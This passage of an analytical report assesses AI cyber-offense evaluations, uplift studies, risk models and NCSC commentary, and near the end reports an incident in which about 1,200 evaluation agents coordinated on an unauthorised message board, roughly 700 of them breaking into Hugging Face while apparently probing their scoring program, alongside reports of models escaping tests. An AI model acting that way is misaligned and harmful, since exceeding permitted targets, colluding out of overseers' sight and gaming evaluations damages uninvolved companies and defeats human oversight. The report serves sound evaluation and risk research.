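| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 68.6% | 3 of 10 runs | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | None of 10 runs | 16 or fewer |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | – | – |

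On the expert-level tasks, the difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is within the margin of error. All four scores are consistent with 105 attempts per model, for example five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If AISI did run 105 attempts per model, GPT-5.5 succeeded only three more times than Mythos Preview. AISI scored Mythos Preview at 73% in its earlier post, so the unexplained change in that model's score is larger than the difference between the two models.

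These two models also performed about the same on the range in April, completing nearly the same number of runs and steps. Both did better than GPT-5.4 on the expert-level tasks and the range, so the two tests gave much the same ranking of the three models.

In May, AISI could no longer distinguish Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5 on its longest isolated tasks. The clearest difference between them was on Cooling Tower, which the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed and GPT-5.5 had failed to complete in April. The newer checkpoint also completed The Last Ones more often than GPT-5.5, 6 times to 3, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

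A scenario thus magnifies differences between models, but ten runs are often too few to confirm them. Hundreds of attempts at isolated tasks might show which model is better while using fewer resources, if the tasks are not too easy and test the skills the scenario needs.

### Which explanations the 2026 completions weakened

In 2026, Mythos Preview completed the 32 steps of The Last Ones alone, and both Astra models later solved Zero Energy in every uninterrupted run. These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Irregular's 2025 diagnosis, that models cannot keep a long operation on course without human help. But poor planning and recovery could still explain why particular models fail. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, never solved Zero Energy, and Irregular found it unreliable at many kinds of operation.

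The completions also show that models no longer need a system like Incalmo to get through a network of many machines. On The Last Ones, the models chose their own commands, although context compaction gave them some help with memory. A more specialised system might still let weaker models succeed or stronger ones finish faster.

Zero Energy provides some evidence that models can succeed even when no one has planted a route for them. It provides less evidence about whether they can find a way into a network from outside, because the router fault gave them access to protected services from the start.

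No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, which strengthens the evidence that token budgets matter. An evaluator who sees a low scenario score at a small budget should therefore raise the budget before looking for other causes.

None of these completions required a model to stay hidden from people looking for it. Poor evasion therefore remains a plausible reason for low scores in scenarios that penalise detection, especially as GPT-6 Astra did no better than Sol on Irregular's isolated evasion tasks. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Running the same model on the same network with and without those defences would show how much of its success depends on nobody trying to stop it.

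## Infer what the scores say about real attackers

Neither task scores nor scenario scores measure uplift, because the model works alone in both kinds of test and neither kind compares attackers who have the model with attackers who don't.

### Calculate uplift

Uplift can be a difference in success rate, time or cost. Two invented cases show how much it can differ from a model's scenario score.

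Model A fails all ten scenarios in a test because it loses track of the operation after gaining its first foothold. But it writes exploits well, and an expert who works alone spends most of her time writing them. Model B completes nine of the ten scenarios. The team that uses it already has software that automates most of an attack, and still has to supervise the model closely because a mistake could alert the target. Labour costs $100 an hour, and each attempt with a model costs $100 in tokens.

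| | Expert alone | Expert with Model A | Team alone | Team with Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios the model completes by itself | – | 0 of 10 | – | 9 of 10 |
| Chance of success | 40% | 60% | 95% | 96% |
| Hours of work per attempt | 100 | 50 | 6 | 5 |
| Cost per attempt | $10,000 | $5,100 | $600 | $600 |
| Cost per success | $25,000 | $8,500 | $632 | $625 |

Model A raises the expert's chance of success by 20 percentage points, halves her working time and cuts her cost per success by 66%. Model B raises the team's chance of success by one percentage point and saves one hour and $7. A novice could easily gain more from Model B, since it could run the whole operation, while Model A would leave the novice to plan it.

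No model could have raised the team's success rate by more than five points. For skilled attackers, time and cost are therefore usually better measures of uplift than success rate.

### Studies of people with and without AI

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised controlled trial that AISI commissioned. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting flaws. Half had access to AI tools. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and focused on less skilled attackers, with participants in several skill tiers.

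RAND found little uplift from AI, a result that Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) summarise as statistically insignificant in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Participants generally struggled even with AI and almost never succeeded in the harder challenges.

The models may have helped even if a trial finds no statistically significant effect. With about 78 people in each group, a trial has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40%, and it will often miss a smaller rise. Comparisons within a skill tier involve fewer people, so they can miss larger rises too. If a tier had 26 people in each group, success would have to rise from 20% to about 55% for the trial to have the same chance of detecting it.

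On the harder challenges, when almost nobody in either group finishes, the difference in success is close to zero even if the people with AI got much further. Partial credit can reveal uplift in such cases, just as it can reveal progress between models that never complete a range.

The trial also ended before April 2026, when a model first completed The Last Ones. In their follow-up, published that June, Sperisen and colleagues compared AI agents with people. They concluded that the AI capabilities of April 2026 make offensive cyber operations much more widely available than 2025 models did, even to people without special expertise.

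This inference is reasonable if an agent can do what assisted people could not, because a novice can then hand the work to the agent instead of asking for advice. It still assumes that the novice can get a model without effective safeguards, set up the agent and point it at a suitable target. A trial in which novices had to do all of this would test the claim directly.

Some evidence from a competition suggests that people can limit a model's performance. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 players in a 24-hour university CTF with 17 new challenges. The players could use an AI assistant, and the researchers analysed 2,299 of the chat messages. They also ran 12 combinations of agent and model on the same challenges.

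The best autonomous agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, at a computing cost of $96.32. The researchers found that ineffective prompts and missing context limited many human players more than the model's reasoning did. Experienced players wrote more detailed prompts and got better results, while novices often repeated a request, hoping for a better answer.

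For an unskilled attacker, then, a model's score when working alone may be a better guide than its record as an assistant. But Tang and colleagues' study had no comparison group without AI, so it doesn't measure uplift. The agents and the players' assistant also used different tools and models, which could explain part of the gap. People could manage some challenges that were hard for the agents, which suggests that a skilled person could still add something.

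Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, has a much larger comparison. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event with 36 challenges. The analysis covers 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight and 958 that did not, and the teams with AI completed challenges at a significantly higher rate. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams with AI had weaker results.

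Teams registered as either human or AI teams, so those with AI may have differed in skill or motivation from the start. The analysis also leaves out teams that never attempted a challenge, about 28% of the registered human teams and 23% of the AI teams. Despite its size, NeuroGrid is therefore a poor basis for estimating uplift precisely.

At the other extreme, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one novice for almost a year. The novice, who was one of the two researchers, had six years of experience operating computer systems but none in hacking. The researchers compared the results she got using an AI agent framework with those of 29 surveyed players from a national competition. They conclude that the framework made it easier to get started by giving her an overview and structure. They rightly avoid statistical tests, because one person cannot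 represent novices in general.

The studies differ on which attackers gain most. NeuroGrid points to experienced teams, but Irregular judged in April 2026 that GPT-5.5's improvements mattered most for novices and moderately skilled operators. Irregular based this on the model's scores, without testing human operators. It also cautioned that its results measure the model's capacity for assisted reasoning, not its effectiveness in real attacks.

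### Turn benchmark scores into estimates of harm

Trials cannot cover every attacker. Nobody could recruit a top state hacking unit for a realistic experiment, and a trial can only test models that already exist. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to fill this gap with risk models that take benchmark scores as their input. They cover nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model works as follows:

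1. The researchers estimate four quantities for a world in which attackers get no significant help from AI: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Multiplying them gives the expected damage per year.
2. They divide the attack into the MITRE ATT&CK stages it requires. The chance of success is the chance of passing the first stage, multiplied by the chance of passing each later stage given success in the one before.
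3. They describe a model's ability by the hardest task it can solve on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.
4. Experts estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model of that ability, and give a range for each estimate.
5. A computer draws many random values from these ranges and combines them into a distribution of possible damage.

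An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), estimated the chance of success for only one step of an attack on a large company.

The calculation multiplies four estimates, so errors in the same direction compound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $25 million a year. If AI raises the numbers to 60 groups, 12 attempts, 8% and $1.1 million, the expected damage rises to about $63 million. But if each of those four new estimates is 30% too high, the true figure is only about $22 million, which is less than before AI.

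With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine cases. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because of the assumption that AI tools would hinder these attackers more than help them. The method also contributed to the fall, because the estimates with AI often had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those without it, which lowered the average.

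Human experts supplied the estimates for attacks that use AI in only one of the nine cases, ransomware attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For the other eight cases, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In the ransomware case, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The method's most uncertain inputs are therefore how many people would attack and how much damage they would do, which no hacking test measures.

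Another assumption is that the two benchmarks are relevant to every stage of an attack. Amateur phishing had the largest increase at the 2025 level of AI, yet neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the manipulation of people. The increase rests on the simulated experts' belief that models can write personalised emails and research their targets. That belief is plausible, but these abilities hardly depend on whether a model can solve a cryptography challenge.

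The risk models also use scores on isolated tasks to estimate success in a whole attack. Murray and colleagues allow for some dependence between stages, but they assume that every stage is necessary and is either passed or failed. Their estimate would be too low for an attacker with a second route, and too high for an AI model that solves tasks well but cannot connect them, unless a person made the connections.

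The researchers' estimates are also higher because they assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities and that defenders don't change their behaviour in response. They expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders, which supports the second assumption in the short term but not for a forecast over several years.

Cybench has also stopped being a useful input. The researchers' estimates for late 2025 assumed that the best model could solve 55% of its tasks, and their highest level assumed that a model could reliably solve all of them. Mythos Preview was already close to that level in April 2026. GPT-6 Astra is far stronger, but improvements since April have no effect on the parts of the risk models that depend on Cybench.

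Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures from their risk models. The risk models are more useful for finding the source of a disagreement. Two people who disagree about how dangerous an AI model is can check whether they differ over its abilities, the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and then look for evidence on that point.

### What cyber ranges leave out

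Scenarios are closer to real attacks than Cybench is, but they also leave things out. The table gives the likely error from reading a range score as the chance of success against a real organisation.

| What the range leaves out | Likely error in the score | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Active defenders | Too high | Nobody investigates alerts or shuts the attacker out |
| Initial access | Too high | The model starts with a connection to the network |
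| Real users | Either direction | Employees can fall for a deception or report one |
| Cloud services | Either direction | They have different protections and different weaknesses |
| Product safeguards | Too high for users of the public product | Evaluators switch the safeguards off |
| Human steering | Too low | A skilled person could correct the model's mistakes |
| Larger budgets | Too low | Some failed runs might have finished |

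Zero Energy was also easier than a fully protected network in other ways. Help Net Security reports that AISI had to turn off a set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and that the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The model also only had to recover one protected password. But the network had none of the old, forgotten systems that give attackers an easy way into many companies.

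How much the lack of defenders in a test range matters depends on the target. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* provides a little evidence from a copy of AISI's own research platform, which had the same monitoring as the real one. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced system recognised some of its aggressive behaviour as anomalous. An organisation with only the basic system would have had no alerts to respond to, so a range without defenders would model it fairly well.

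The same exercise also provides evidence about cloud services, which Zero Energy doesn't include. One model, starting with an ordinary researcher's access, found a five-step attack that reached other users' data, at a cost of less than £150 in tokens. Nobody had planted the weakness, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is one case on one platform, but it is some evidence that models' capabilities extend beyond the kind of network AISI simulates.

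Initial access is a larger gap. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives figures from the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote services. Isolated tasks such as those in CVE-Bench provide some evidence about attacks on public-facing applications, but a range with no employees cannot show whether a model would succeed at phishing.

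Safeguards and human steering affect different attackers. Someone who uses the public version of a closed model faces its safeguards and may not know enough to steer it. A state team with its own copy of an open-weight model has neither problem. An evaluator should choose an attacker before deciding which rows of the table apply, because the errors don't generally cancel out.

The chance that an attack succeeds is the chance of getting in, multiplied by the chance of reaching the goal from there if nobody intervenes, multiplied by the chance that defenders don't stop the attack first. A range such as Zero Energy provides evidence only about the second of these. If the second were 100% and the other two were 20% each (invented figures), the attack would succeed 4% of the time.

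But an attacker may not care which company is the victim. If a model has a 4% chance against each of 50 similar companies, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is 87%. The 50 attempts would cost about $8,400 at $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. Real outcomes would not be fully independent, since a method that fails against one company may fail against others for the same reason, and defenders share warnings. Even so, a model that is unreliable against any particular company can still be dangerous to companies as a group.

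### The NCSC's reading of Zero Energy

The NCSC draws a similar distinction. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called the Zero Energy result a significant step up. But according to Infosecurity Magazine, he said it does not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He also does not see it as evidence that a model could evade a capable team of defenders.

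Haigh also thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. The two views are compatible because Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, as Haigh points out, and many organisations have no capable team watching for intruders. He bases his judgement about company networks on the NCSC's knowledge of ordinary security practice as well as on AISI's test, and he gives no figure for the share at risk.

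The judgement applies to models without their safeguards. The developer of a closed model can improve its safeguards, restrict access or withdraw it. AISI points out that developers lose these options once they release a model's weights, because anyone can then remove the safeguards and run a private copy. Defenders can therefore use the time between a closed model and an open-weight model of similar ability to prepare.

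Haigh expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027, citing AISI's finding that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier. OpenAI began to release Astra in September 2026, so that lag would put the date between January and March 2027. The lag of almost seven months that AISI found for GLM-5.2 in its cyber ranges would put it in April. Both estimates assume that the lag stays about the same and that developers keep releasing their strongest models openly. One slow or cancelled release could change the date by months, so "during 2027" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

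The NCSC has updated its advice as the models have improved. In an earlier assessment of the threat up to 2027, it said that attackers were already exploiting newly disclosed flaws within days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten this further. It also expected AI to help find zero-days, particularly for skilled groups able to adapt models or build their own. The models that solved Zero Energy, however, were general-purpose. Haigh now tells organisations to fix flaws within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

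### GTG-1002: a skilled team with a model

Real attacks can reveal uplift that tests of a model working alone would miss. GTG-1002, an intrusion campaign that came to light in 2025, is a good example because the attackers divided the work between people and a frontier model. Irregular describes the division:

| The model supported | The human operators kept |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The choice of targets |
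| Exploit development | Verification of the model's results |
| Planning of movement between machines | Key decisions |
| Handling of data | |

The attackers had also built software to coordinate the model's work. Irregular concluded from the campaign that such a system can significantly increase a skilled team's effectiveness and output.

At the time, no model had completed The Last Ones, and Irregular thought that models could not run whole intrusions. A reader who took low scenario scores as a sign of low risk would have underestimated the risk from this team. The operators gave direction and corrected errors, which Irregular found models do badly, while the model sped up tasks it could already do. The team was much like the expert with Model A in the invented example.

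Tests with a flag also don't measure the time people spend dealing with false results. The GTG-1002 model sometimes reported flaws that did not exist or misdescribed the data it had found, so the operators routinely checked its work. A wrong answer in a CTF challenge carries little penalty, but in a real operation someone has to spend time on it. In AISI's cloud exercise, asking a model to review source code took the least effort to set up but eventually took the most human time, because experienced engineers had to sort the serious reports from the rest. An estimate of uplift should subtract the time spent checking the model's results.

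We can't measure uplift from the GTG-1002 campaign, because nobody knows what the same team would have achieved against the same targets without the model. The campaign was also detected. Teams that used models more quietly may be missing from the public record, so known cases could mislead readers about how well AI-assisted attackers avoid detection.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026 while taking part in a cyber evaluation, with no human attacker directing them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

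METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they were trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

The usual tests don't measure cooperation on this scale. AISI's range results come from separate runs, and the standard formula for the chance of at least one success applies only when attempts don't affect one another. Agents that share what they find can build on one another's progress, so a group could succeed where every separate attempt would fail. But they can also spread a mistaken idea through the group. Evaluators would have to test groups of agents on the same range to learn which effect is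 stronger.

The intrusion is also evidence that agents can succeed against a real company, with real users and systems that weren't built for a test. But one known success isn't enough to estimate how often similar groups of agents would succeed. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, the model it later rated Critical, was not involved.

Uplift is the wrong measure for an event like this, because there was no attacker whose performance could improve. Estimates of expected harm that start from the number of human attackers would also have left it out. Evaluators can include such cases by counting how often agents go outside their permitted targets, as AISI did after its own incident that month, and adding those attempts to people's deliberate ones.

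UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026) connects the NCSC's public warning that August to incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their tests and hacked several organisations. The NCSC called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset, during development as well as use. A company can be hacked because someone else's test goes wrong, even if nobody chose to attack it.
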